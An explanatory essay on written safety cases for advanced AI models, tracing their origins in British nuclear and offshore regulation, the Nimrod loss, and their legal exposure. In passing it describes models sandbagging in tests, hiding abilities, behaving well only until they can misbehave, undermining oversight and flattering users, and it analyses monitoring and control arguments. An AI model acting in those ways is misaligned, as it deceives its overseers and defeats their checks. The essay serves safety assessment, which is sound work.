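# What AI developers' written safety cases should contain, and how liability and disclosure law shape them

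## What is a safety case, and what else do AI developers write about safety?

A safety case is a document that argues step by step, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Before major decisions, such as whether to start up a plant, companies in nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil write a safety case, and someone other than the writer reviews it. Since 2024, government researchers, academics and several companies that build advanced AI models have proposed safety cases for training or releasing powerful models.

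AI companies also write company-wide safety policies, safety reports on single models, and periodic risk assessments. These differ from a safety case in what they cover and who reads them, and the differences matter a good deal when a company has to consider which documents a court might see.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a county engineer has to set the weight limit for an old steel bridge. She claims that the bridge is safe for any single vehicle of up to 20 tonnes, in ordinary traffic, until the next inspection in two years. Her evidence is the original drawings, a laboratory test on steel from one of the beams, a calculation of the stress in each part, and a trial in which a crew parked 30 tonnes of gravel trucks at midspan and measured how far the deck sagged.

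The folder alone does not justify the sign. Someone who had only the trial results would have to guess why a test with 30 tonnes in the middle of the bridge is evidence about 20 tonnes near one end. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the limit. The calculation identifies the beam under the greatest stress, the steel sample came from that beam, the trial load was 1.5 times the limit, and the deck sprang back afterwards. A reader can check each step and dispute a specific one.

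A colleague objects that the trial took place in August and that old steel can turn brittle in a hard frost. Safety engineers call this kind of objection a defeater, meaning a specific reason why a claim might be false or an argument might fail. The engineer can respond by testing the steel cold, lowering the limit or closing the bridge in winter. But she should decide how much safety margin is enough before the trial, because she could make almost any bridge pass by choosing the margin afterwards. A safety case's acceptance criterion is the level of remaining risk it treats as tolerable, and the writer has to fix it before anyone judges the evidence.

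Safety cases for AI have the same parts. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) lists them as a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) emphasizes the argument most. It says that neither a collection of useful information nor a checklist of good practices is a safety case, and that the reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. Its illustrative acceptance criterion for an AI model requires the yearly chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths to be below one in ten million.

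### From British reactors to the North Sea

The British nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction there to 1965. The opening provisions of that year's Nuclear Installations Act, *Control of certain nuclear installations and operations*, barred everyone except the state's atomic energy authority from running a reactor on an unlicensed site, apart from reactors in ships and other vehicles. Today, licence conditions applied by the Office for Nuclear Regulation require an operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to make arrangements to review its cases periodically.

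Some early safety reports helped the operator as much as the inspector. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the Central Electricity Generating Board, which built and ran the power stations, feared that inspectors would demand changes late in construction. The practice of writing a preliminary safety report before construction grew out of that fear.

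A fire on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform that Occidental operated in the North Sea, led to the use of safety cases offshore. The explosions and fire on 6 July 1988 killed 167 men. According to a Commons debate in Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, believed that gas had leaked when night staff tried to restart a pump, unaware that a safety valve was missing.

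Regular government inspections and a fine for an earlier accident did not prevent the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster. Hansard (1990) records the Commons exchange in November 1990, when the energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented Lord Cullen's findings. Inspectors had found deficiencies on their visits. Occidental had been fined for an accident in which its permit-to-work system, which tells one crew what another has taken apart, had broken down. The department's own investigators named possible failings in the same system as one element in the 1988 disaster. Frank Dobson, for the opposition, said that the earlier accident had killed someone in 1987 and that Occidental had not changed its arrangements afterwards. Lord Cullen criticised the company's senior managers for being "too easily satisfied that safety was being maintained", and the state's inspection system for putting too little emphasis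 on auditing how the company managed safety.

He made 106 recommendations. The main one required every operator to carry out a formal assessment of its own installation and present the result to the regulator as a safety case, covering the company's safety management, its control of major hazards, and the means of refuge, evacuation and rescue. A new platform could not start work until the regulator had accepted its case. New regulations would mostly set goals and leave the operator to show how it met them, although Lord Cullen expected some detailed rules to remain. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) described the old system as one set of rigid regulations for all installations, enforced by inspection. Under the new system, operators had to identify the hazards on their own platforms and show that they could work safely.

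Tony Barrell, who ran the new offshore regulator, explained the importance of the word "demonstrate" by comparing offshore safety cases with the safety reports that chemical plants on land already had to file. Those reports only had to give certain information, wrote Barrell (1992) in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, whereas an offshore safety case had to show that the arrangements were adequate. Risks to people had to be as low as "reasonably practicable". An operator could leave a risk in place if the time, trouble and cost of removing it were out of all proportion to the risk, but the operator had to prove this.

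Parliament's regulations followed in 1992, and from the end of November 1995 it was illegal to run an installation in British waters without an accepted safety case. Regulations from 2005 replaced them and, according to the Health and Safety Executive, still implement Lord Cullen's central recommendation.

It is hard to establish whether the change made platforms safer. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reported evidence of a substantial reduction in risk. It also drew on interviews in which outside researchers asked people at 21 companies what had shaped their safety management. Nine companies acknowledged that the regulations had a direct influence, and most of the others named Lord Cullen's report. Managers liked the concept but complained about the bureaucracy. Nobody could isolate the effect of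 the written cases, because a disaster, a famous inquiry and new engineering rules all affected the industry in the same few years. The Health and Safety Executive also ran the regime that its published evaluation assessed.

### How the idea reached AI developers

In 2024 the AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* set out a research programme on safety cases. The institute, a British government body that studies advanced AI, used the Ministry of Defence's definition, which requires a safety case to be compelling, comprehensible and valid for a given application in a given environment. It pointed to Anthropic, which had written of "affirmative cases" in its draft policies for more capable models, and to Google DeepMind, which had named a safety case, tested by a red team (people whose job is to break the safeguards), as one of its levels of protection. The institute said researchers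 did not yet understand AI safety well enough to write full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of the day, so it proposed to start with sketches.

Two years later the term had become more established in company policy, though unevenly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that every developer of advanced models "make a strong argument" for safety once its models reach certain capabilities, but states that Anthropic cannot commit to following these industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases "an aspirational north star". By November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes it had introduced.

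Specialists from the older industries question whether AI safety cases deserve the name. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law at York, object that AI researchers mostly argue from tests on a finished model. They argue that careful decisions throughout its design, rather than successful tests, make an aircraft safe to fly. On their view, a safety case starts with the first design choices and continues until the system goes out of service. They worry that a case covering only the finished model could become what engineers call paper safety, documentation that satisfies a requirement without changing how safe the system is. They are mainly criticizing the research literature, so their objection does not settle what companies do internally, and OpenAI's September text does at least cover training as well as release. Their warning about the term still seems fair, because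 a company can call a document a safety case without having done most of the work that the term implies in a nuclear plant.

### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

| Document | What it covers | What it would be for the bridge | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | One system in one setting, and why it is safe enough | The engineer's argument for the 20-tonne sign | The managers or board who must decide; an independent reviewer or auditor; a regulator, where one exists |
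| Safety framework | How the company assesses and limits severe risks across all its advanced models | The county's manual for rating every bridge | Staff who apply it; the board; regulators; the public |
| System card | One model at its release: tests, results and safeguards | The published results of the trial | Customers, outside researchers, the public |
| Risk report | The severe risks that the company's models pose, and why it considers them acceptable | A regular account of the danger on all the county's bridges, and of why they stay open | The chief executive and board; staff; outside reviewers; the public, with some passages removed |

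A typical safety framework names dangerous capabilities, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons, and the precautions that each would call for. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, traces the idea to 2023 and counts 12 such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first in September of that year, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

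Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case requires more than following the developer's own framework. If the central argument is that a model stays below the framework's thresholds, the developer must also explain why a model below those thresholds is safe enough to release. Similarly, an engineer who rates a bridge exactly as the manual prescribes still needs a reason to think the manual is right about that kind of bridge.

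A system card can also fall short by giving every test result that a safety case would need without explaining what the results together show about the system's safety.

The risk report is the document closest to a safety case. Anthropic's policy commits it to producing one every three to six months, covering all of its publicly available models and certain models that it uses only internally, whereas its system cards accompany individual releases. For each threat, the company must analyse the risk that remains after its precautions and explain whether the benefits justify it. A safety case fails if the risk exceeds a limit that its writer set beforehand. A risk report has no such limit, so a candid one might well include a finding that the risk is high. Anthropic undertakes to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, and its policy allows it to go ahead partly because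 other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must explicitly approve the report.

Different readers also get different versions of the report. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full final report, which the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve. The public receives a redacted version, and the company must disclose each redaction and should briefly justify it. The policy requires an outside review when a report is heavily redacted and covers highly capable models, or when the oversight trust requests one. The outside reviewers see almost everything, but a footnote allows Anthropic to withhold material from them if sharing it would endanger the company's legal right to treat it as confidential. Anthropic expects to do this rarely.

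Safety cases are still read mostly inside the companies that write them. Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute consider them most useful, for now, in a company's own decisions, and imagine that developers will later share them with third parties and publish them in some form. All these plans leave out the courts, which may want to see any of the four documents after an accident, along with the drafts and the emails about them.

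### The legal terms

Most lawsuits over accidental harm claim negligence, which means that the defendant had a duty to protect the injured person and injured them by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. These cases depend heavily on which dangers the defendant knew about or should have foreseen. In the United States, the injured side can look for evidence of this through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents.

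Privilege is a legal rule that keeps certain communications out of discovery, chiefly those that seek or give legal advice. Copying a lawyer in on an ordinary test report does not usually make it privileged. Punitive damages are money a court awards on top of compensation to punish conduct such as conscious disregard of a danger. A safe harbour is a rule that reduces or removes liability for those who meet stated conditions.

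Other rules apply before any accident. A duty to disclose is a legal duty to hand over or publish specified information. For instance, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A duty to give reasons is a legal duty to explain a decision in a form that others can check. The county could satisfy a duty to disclose with the results of the gravel-truck trial, but it would need the argument for 20 tonnes to satisfy a duty to give reasons. Barrell (1992) made much the same distinction between chemical plants' reports and oil platforms' safety cases.

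### The same page in two settings

Thirty years after Piper Alpha, Lord Cullen told a conference in Aberdeen that disasters had often followed warning signs in reports, earlier incidents or the workplace. On Piper Alpha, he said, management had "failed to accept" the signs of danger, according to The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*. A good safety case is partly a way to record such signs and show them to someone with the power to act.

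Suppose the colleague who worried about frost writes his objection into the file in October, the county leaves the sign as it is, and the bridge gives way in January under an 18-tonne truck. His note was the most valuable page in the file because it described how the bridge would fail, and it is now the most valuable page for the injured driver's lawsuit because it shows that the county knew. If the county had closed the bridge at the first frost, the note would have been evidence of its care, but nobody who writes such a note can be certain what their employer will do with it.

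An AI developer is in the same position when its staff write down that a test may understate what a model can do, or that a safeguard has a gap. Such a document can be the most useful one for finding a danger, and can also be the strongest evidence against the developer.

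## What should a written safety case contain?

No standard specifies what a safety case for an advanced AI model must contain. Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) that engineers who build car electronics or aircraft software can look up how much rigour a given danger requires, whereas AI developers have to decide this themselves. The usual starting point is the four components that Buhl and colleagues proposed: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The twelve parts below subdivide those four and add some that safety engineers expect, such as the name of whoever accepts the remaining risk.

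### The twelve parts

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a hypothetical model, Heron, for one year. The developer's staff worry that Heron could help untrained people break into computer systems. A full safety case would also cover other dangers, but this example covers only cyberattacks.

| Part | In Heron's case | What a reader cannot check if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| System and setting | The March version with its filters, on the developer's own servers, open to anyone with an account | Whether the developer tested the same system that customers will use |
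| Hazards | An untrained person uses Heron to find a flaw in a water company's software | Whether the developer overlooked a way of doing harm |
| Acceptance criterion | Heron must not raise an untrained person to the level of a trained beginner | Whether the developer picked the limit after seeing the scores |
| Top claim | Selling access for a year keeps the cyber risk within that limit | What would count as the developer being wrong |
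| Sub-claims | Four narrower statements about the tests | Which part of the top claim a test result supports |
| Argument | Why the four statements together are enough | Whether the top claim follows even if all four are true |
| Evidence and its limits | Scores, logs, hours of effort, known weaknesses of the tests | How much weight the scores can bear |
| Assumptions | Nobody steals the model's files | What has to stay true outside the test room |
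| Defeaters and answers | "The testers stopped after ten attempts", with a reply | Whether anyone looked for objections, and what came of them |
| Remaining risk | Heron still saves a skilled attacker some time | What the public is still exposed to |
| Conditions under which the case lapses | One year, or a new tool that raises Heron's scores | Whether the case still applies today |
| Person accountable | A named executive who can refuse the release | Who accepted the remaining risk |

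The description of the system has to cover more than the model. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, include the surrounding software and the people who review suspicious outputs. In the worked example by Buhl and colleagues, the developer states how it trained the model, who can get an account and how staff learn of suspected misuse. The example also allows for a year of improvement in the tools and prompts that people use with the model. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall one whose files it has published, so Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, expect the safety case for a published model to cover a longer period.

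Feakins and colleagues use the definitions in an international standard, where a hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Goemans and colleagues describe each danger by naming an attacker, a method and a target. They would have the developer test at least the easiest combinations, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning does not cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet. For those, they rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline, but they admit that harm could occur before anyone notices it and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

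*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) shows how to derive safety requirements from hazards, using the example of a satellite with a neural network that detects wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the alert service must identify 95% of the active fires in the satellite's images, locate each to within 200 metres and raise the alarm within three hours of the fire's start. The other hazard is that crews drive to a fire that does not exist, so the service must not raise more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. Because the document states the harm that each requirement is meant to prevent, a reader can challenge a figure such as the 200 metres as too lax.

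Writers on AI disagree about whether the acceptance criterion should be a number. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the period of release. For a one-year release, that is 10,000 times looser than the example from Buhl and colleagues, for disasters of broadly similar size. Goemans and colleagues prefer to state the criterion in words. They argue that nobody can yet reliably convert test scores into probabilities of that kind, and that a figure would suggest a rigour the field does not have, though they concede that words leave a lot of room for interpretation. A developer can also set a comparative criterion, as makers of self-driving cars do when they undertake that their cars will be at least as safe as a human driver.

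A top claim such as "Heron poses no unacceptable cyber risk" is too broad to test, so the writer breaks it down into statements narrow enough to check against evidence. Goemans and colleagues mostly do this in two ways. One is to split a claim into parts, which works only if the parts cover everything and several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. The other is to replace a claim with a similar one that can be tested. Heron's developer cannot let it attack a real water company, so it gives Heron exercises that involve finding a hidden string of text in a practice system. The developer then has to explain why failing the exercises means Heron would also fail at a real attack.

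A safety case should give the limits of its evidence as much space as the results. People under commercial pressure might choose exercises that the model does badly on. The scores also mean little unless someone has measured how well people do without the model, and volunteers in a study may not try as hard as criminals would. Testers can underestimate a model's abilities because they put in too little effort or because the model deliberately underperforms, known as sandbagging. Developers can check for this by training the model further on worked solutions and seeing whether its scores jump. Even then, Goemans and colleagues note, a hostile state may have better training examples than the developer.

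Their template also shows why a safety case should state its assumptions. They assume that every cyberattack is either of a known kind or a new kind, which is true by definition. They also assume, without evidence, that low effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons testers might miss an ability. A reader could reasonably reject the second assumption, but only if it is written down.

Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to look for defeaters, with the explicit goal of finding flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. They would prioritize defeaters by how much each matters to the safety case's logic or to confidence in it, how likely it is to hold up, and how much work it would take to resolve. Clymer and colleagues go further and propose that independent experts write a rival "risk case", so that a regulator hears both sides as a court would. Feakins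 and colleagues reply that British military authorities had already considered and rejected risk cases, which were originally a replacement for safety cases, not an addition to them. Either method leaves the developer with a written list of ways its product might be dangerous, which gives it reason both to answer every item promptly and to keep the list short.

Some risk always remains after safety engineers have tried to remove a hazard and then to reduce its likelihood or severity, so they finally ask a "risk owner" to accept what is left or pay for more work. Feakins and colleagues sketch how this process applies to a model's knowledge about weapons. A developer cannot remove all such knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. This training can make the model more inclined to flatter its users, and the risk owner then has to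 accept that risk too.

The British test of what is "reasonably practicable" weighs the cost of a precaution against the risk. Feakins and colleagues think the test also helps where the possible harm is human extinction and its severity looks infinite. It is hard to see how, because if the harm is infinite, no precaution is too expensive and the owner could never stop adding more.

A safety case also needs an end date and a list of events that would end it sooner. Buhl and colleagues suggest listing a new jailbreak, meaning a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, or a marked improvement in the tools that people use with the model. If the case relies on the model refusing a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should keep measuring that share after release. Buhl and colleagues also want different people to write the case, review it and challenge it. The document should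 say who makes the final decision.

### Two ways of drawing the argument

Safety engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram as well as writing it out. The two common notations are Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). CAE has only the three elements in its name, while GSN has six, including separate elements for background facts and assumptions, and joins them with two kinds of connector.

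| Heron's safety case | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| "Selling access for a year keeps the cyber risk within the limit" | Claim | Goal |
| "We show this by way of four narrower statements" | Argument | Strategy |
| "These four statements cover everything that matters" | Side-claim attached to the argument | Assumption or justification |
| "The March version, on our own servers" | Part of the claim's wording | Context |
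| The test logs | Evidence | Solution |

Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because newcomers find it easier to read. GSN has been used for longer in dangerous industries, and Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in it. The word "argument" can confuse readers who move between the two, because in CAE it means the link between one claim and whatever supports it, while people who work in GSN use it for the whole structure.

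A diagram makes missing steps in an argument easier to spot. Feakins and colleagues found one in the template by Goemans and colleagues, where the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on a monitoring scheme, a revision procedure and an emergency plan. No argument connects this evidence to the claim. A company could have all three and still release a model that invents a new attack.

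Habli and colleagues use an extension of GSN in which a black square on a link refers the reader to a separate argument about how far to trust that link. They put one beside the list of hazards, where the writer has to explain who drew up the list and how they checked it. Neither notation has become standard for advanced AI, and Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute list the choice as an open question.

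### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

Engineers were already writing safety cases for machine learning in cars and hospitals when researchers began to consider them for general-purpose models. The literature on safety cases for these models grew out of two 2024 papers, one by Clymer and colleagues and the other by Buhl and colleagues. Feakins and colleagues criticise both papers but acknowledge that the AI Security Institute built on Clymer's and that the International AI Safety Report used both to define "safety case".

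Clymer and colleagues illustrate their four types of argument with a robber and a diamond. The diamond might be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because the robber is in jail (control), because this particular robber does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm says it is safe (deference). They expect developers to move through these arguments in that order as models become more capable.

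Heron's developer relies on an inability argument, so it must show that Heron could not do the damage in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The red team also has to be about as good at finding dangerous uses as the public will be. This is hard to prove, so Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety. If Heron fails even at much easier versions of the dangerous task, a clever new prompt is less likely to enable it to do the real one. They rate this argument strong for weak models but expect it to stop working as models become more capable, because a model that could do half of a large economy's mental work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

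In a control argument, the developer accepts that an unrestricted model might do harm, but claims that restrictions and monitoring prevent it. Clymer and colleagues give a simple calculation of the risk from a model that tries to cause a disaster by itself. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the developer catches it with probability *c*, and otherwise it fails unnoticed. If the attempts are independent and the developer shuts everything down at the first one it catches, the chance that a success comes first is *s* / (*s* + *c*). With a 1% chance of success and a 19% chance of detection on each attempt, that is 5%. In practice the model may learn from unnoticed failures, so Clymer and colleagues suggest letting it practise several times before measuring *s*.

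In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause a disaster and claims that it reliably behaves well. But good behaviour in tests may not continue after deployment. Users may try things that the testers did not, a very rare input may set off a dangerous response, or the model may be behaving well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought that ruling out the last possibility would take fundamental advances in research. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of another AI system, and first has to show that this system is competent and honest. Clymer and colleagues grade sixteen sample arguments by how soon a developer could use them, how strong they are and how well they would work for very powerful models, and none gets the top grade on all three.

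Buhl and colleagues were more concerned with how such arguments would fit into decisions. They urged companies to start writing safety cases at once, because practice would improve the methods, but warned decision-makers not to rely on the early ones. They also held that a company should not release a sufficiently advanced model until it can produce an adequate case. They accept that these positions together would stop some releases. One use they list for regulators is deciding, after the event, whether a developer was negligent in releasing a model, and a developer who expects that use will read its own draft differently.

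### What four sub-claims add up to

Heron's safety case rests on four sub-claims, and its top claim needs all of them:

- The developer scored the exercises correctly (2% chance of being false).
- The exercises include the easiest kinds of attack (5%).
- A model that fails the exercises could not help with the real attacks (3%).
- The testers got Heron to do everything it is capable of (10%).

These percentages are judgements, and two careful people might well give different ones. Barrett and colleagues tried to make such estimates repeatable by using language models to simulate an expert panel. Another team could rerun the simulation and compare the answers, but agreement between runs would not show that the estimates were right.

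The probability that all four sub-claims hold depends on how their failures are related, as well as on the four percentages. It is lowest, at 80%, if no two sub-claims ever fail together, because the chances of failure then add up to 20%. If the failures are independent, it is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90, or about 81%. It is highest, at 90%, if the other three sub-claims fail only in cases where the testers have also missed something. The reader's doubt could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 20%, so the document has to state how the failures are related.

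Clymer and colleagues' rule for this is that the probability of A and B both holding is the probability of B multiplied by the probability of A given B. Suppose one inexperienced team both designed and ran Heron's exercises, and that whenever its exercises were unrealistic, it also failed to bring out what Heron could do. Those two sub-claims then have a 90% probability of both holding, compared with 87% if they were independent. With the other two still independent, the total rises from 81% to about 84%, because the shared cause makes the failures overlap.

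A second argument raises the overall probability when the developer offers it as a backup. Suppose the developer also argues that its monitoring would stop any serious misuse, and this holds in 70% of the cases where the inability argument fails. The probability that at least one argument holds is then 1 − (0.30 × 0.19), or about 94%. But the people who underestimated Heron may also have designed the monitoring for a weaker model. If the backup would hold in only 20% of those cases, the figure falls to about 85%. A reader who knows only that there are two arguments cannot tell which figure applies to Heron.

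Confidence in an argument falls quickly as the argument gets longer. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a cyber safety case with seven components and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each, whether they added up the doubts or multiplied the probabilities. They doubt that anyone could reach such levels for judgements about uncertain future events, although they suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help.

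Suppose an auditor finds that the testers gave Heron too few attempts. The last sub-claim is then false and the inability argument fails, because nobody now knows what Heron can do. But Heron may still be as harmless as its developer thought. So the 19% is the chance that the document fails to support its conclusion, and the chance of actual harm could be far smaller. Barrett and colleagues compare this with a weather forecaster who predicts sun and is right 19 times out of 20. That 95% describes the forecaster's record, which is separate from the forecast.

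Even so, a weak argument cannot support a very strict limit. Suppose the limit were a yearly chance of disaster of one in ten million, and a sensible reader would put the chance at one in a thousand without the argument. A 19% chance of having to fall back on that estimate adds about one in 5,000 to the yearly risk, nearly 1,900 times the limit. The developer could make the figures look better by choosing a looser limit, which is another reason to fix the limit before testing starts.

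### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues, most of them safety engineers at York, thought the new literature treated the model separately from everything around it. In 2025 they proposed the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, an overall structure into which a developer can fit narrower arguments. A balanced argument weighs safety against other values such as privacy and fairness. An integrated argument connects the technical claims with claims about the people and organisations that use the system. A grounded argument follows the established methods of safety engineering.

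The structure has an ethical argument at the top about who benefits from the system and who bears its risks. For instance, no group should bear risk without benefiting. This argument rests on a second one about the whole system in its setting, such as a ferry with its crew and busy harbour. The second argument rests on arguments about the AI models inside the system, whether task-specific or general-purpose. Habli and colleagues fit the four types of argument from Clymer and colleagues into this lowest level. For each dangerous ability, the developer argues either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that something reduces the risk, such as trustworthy behaviour or oversight by a credible AI adviser.

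They argue that a model does not do harm on its own. When a company worries that its model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon, it assumes that someone wants one and can get the materials. A safety case should state those assumptions, since some of the best precautions may not involve the model. They make an exception for behaviour that would be alarming in any setting, such as hiding abilities during tests or undermining oversight. Developers should establish with high confidence that a model does not behave this way, and assess its safety once they know where it will be used.

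The BIG argument is still a template. Habli and colleagues admit that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into testable requirements, and they say worked cases on real systems are urgently needed. Unlike a general-purpose model, most of their examples, such as the satellite or a robot that helps people dress, have one job and a setting that somebody can describe.

### The finished model and the decisions behind it

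In March 2026 Feakins and colleagues, including Habli, objected that AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model, whereas safety engineers start from hazards and record how each design decision dealt with them. Clymer and colleagues do say that they focus on deployment decisions. The AI papers recommend safety cases because nuclear power and aviation use them. Part of the objection is that AI researchers can no longer appeal to those industries' experience if they leave out the methods those industries use. That seems right, although the experience is weaker support than either side might like, since Habli and colleagues themselves note that critics find little robust evidence that safety cases work.

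A hospital example from the BIG paper best shows what the engineers want. A team trained a system to recommend drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One known hazard is a sudden change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. The system initially recommended a large change in 35% of cases, while doctors had made one in 3% of the same cases. The team altered what the system could observe, added a penalty for large changes and retrained it, which reduced the rate to 8%. A safety case for this system can include the hazard, the design changes and their effect. The team would also have to justify the remaining 8% in the safety case, since it is still more than double the doctors' rate.

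Feakins and colleagues would have the safety case for an advanced model include decisions such as which dangerous material to filter out of the training data. They would also have managers consider, before building a new design that performs better but hides more of its reasoning, whether it is worth the risk. A hazard log would track each danger and the work staff had agreed to do on it. The top claim in their own sketch of a safety case is that a system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The sketch covers two hazardous events, deceptive behaviour by the model and help with weapons of mass destruction, and includes controls for each during development, at release and afterwards.

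The objection is somewhat unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who described a safety case as a document that the developer starts during design and keeps up to date after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but think Buhl and colleagues discussed it too briefly.

A more serious reply is that nobody knows how to list all the hazards. The hospital team had one drug, one dangerous pattern and doctors' records to compare with. Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for a model that anyone can use for anything, and Goemans and colleagues call this kind of incompleteness perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases. Feakins and colleagues concede that it is unclear which hazardous events a developer should include, or who should decide. Their own sketch, offered as a basic illustration, includes only two hazardous events.

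The methods are also new, which is why the AI Security Institute began with sketches of safety cases. An aircraft engineer can usually explain how a stronger bolt prevents a particular failure, but AI developers don't understand their models well enough to trace behaviour back to training. Habli and colleagues accept much of this. They say designing for safety is perhaps one of the hardest objectives for frontier models because of how companies build them, and they suggest applying it mainly to the products and services that use the models.

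This reply justifies an incomplete list of hazards, but not the omission of decisions the developer made, such as what it filtered from the training data, or which safer design it rejected and why. The people involved know these things at the time and can record them with little effort, while a reviewer who sees only the finished model cannot recover them. It is harder to say how much such a record should raise anyone's confidence, because for most of the dangers in dispute nobody can yet measure what a training decision achieved, the way the hospital team did.

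## What keeps a safety case from becoming a formality?

A safety case can have all twelve parts and still be wrong. A fire destroyed one British military aircraft about 18 months after its safety case was finished, even though the safety case had a numbered entry for that fire hazard.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The defence secretary later appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation lawyer, to examine the wider causes. In the *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, published in 2009 and usually called the Nimrod Review, he concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air duct. He found design flaws in that duct, which dated from about 1969, and in two later additions by the manufacturer,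 a second duct in about 1979 and a permanent refuelling system in about 1989. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the pipes ran at 400 degrees. The crew had no way to reach or put out a fire there.

Military rules required a safety case for such aircraft from September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had already begun in April 2001. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

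BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot-air ducts, was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards were outstanding. The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone who was inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, then signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team later went through the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable".

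Most of those involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they believed that the Nimrod, which had flown successfully for 30 years, was "safe anyway". They also worked in a ministry under heavy financial pressure, where the logistics organisation had a target of cutting its costs by 20% in five years. In November 2004, with the safety case still unfinished, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have served as a warning.

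He judged that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. That claim is more convincing than most made in hindsight, because the actual safety case had already listed the hazard and only the assessment of it was unfinished.

Despite all this, Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases. He recommended one short document for each aircraft, written in-house with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also recommended a new independent regulator for military airworthiness. He wanted to rename the documents "risk cases", to remind authors that their job was to manage risk. In his 2017 speech he endorsed advice from York engineers John McDermid and Tim Kelly that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should show where work remains.

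### Why authors find what they look for

Haddon-Cave called many military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson makes a similar objection to safety cases in general. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises two of her criticisms. One is that safety case authors often try to assure safety after the design is finished. The other is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for a conclusion already reached and ignore evidence against it.

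Suppose Heron's developer asks an engineer to show that the model cannot help with a break-in. After Heron fails ten exercises, she has her evidence and starts writing. If the developer had instead asked her how Heron might help a criminal, she would have responded to the same ten failures by trying an eleventh method. She could be honest in both cases and still stop looking much sooner in the first.

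In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, call the risk of confirmation bias credible. They reject some other objections as resting on false premises, such as the belief that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development.

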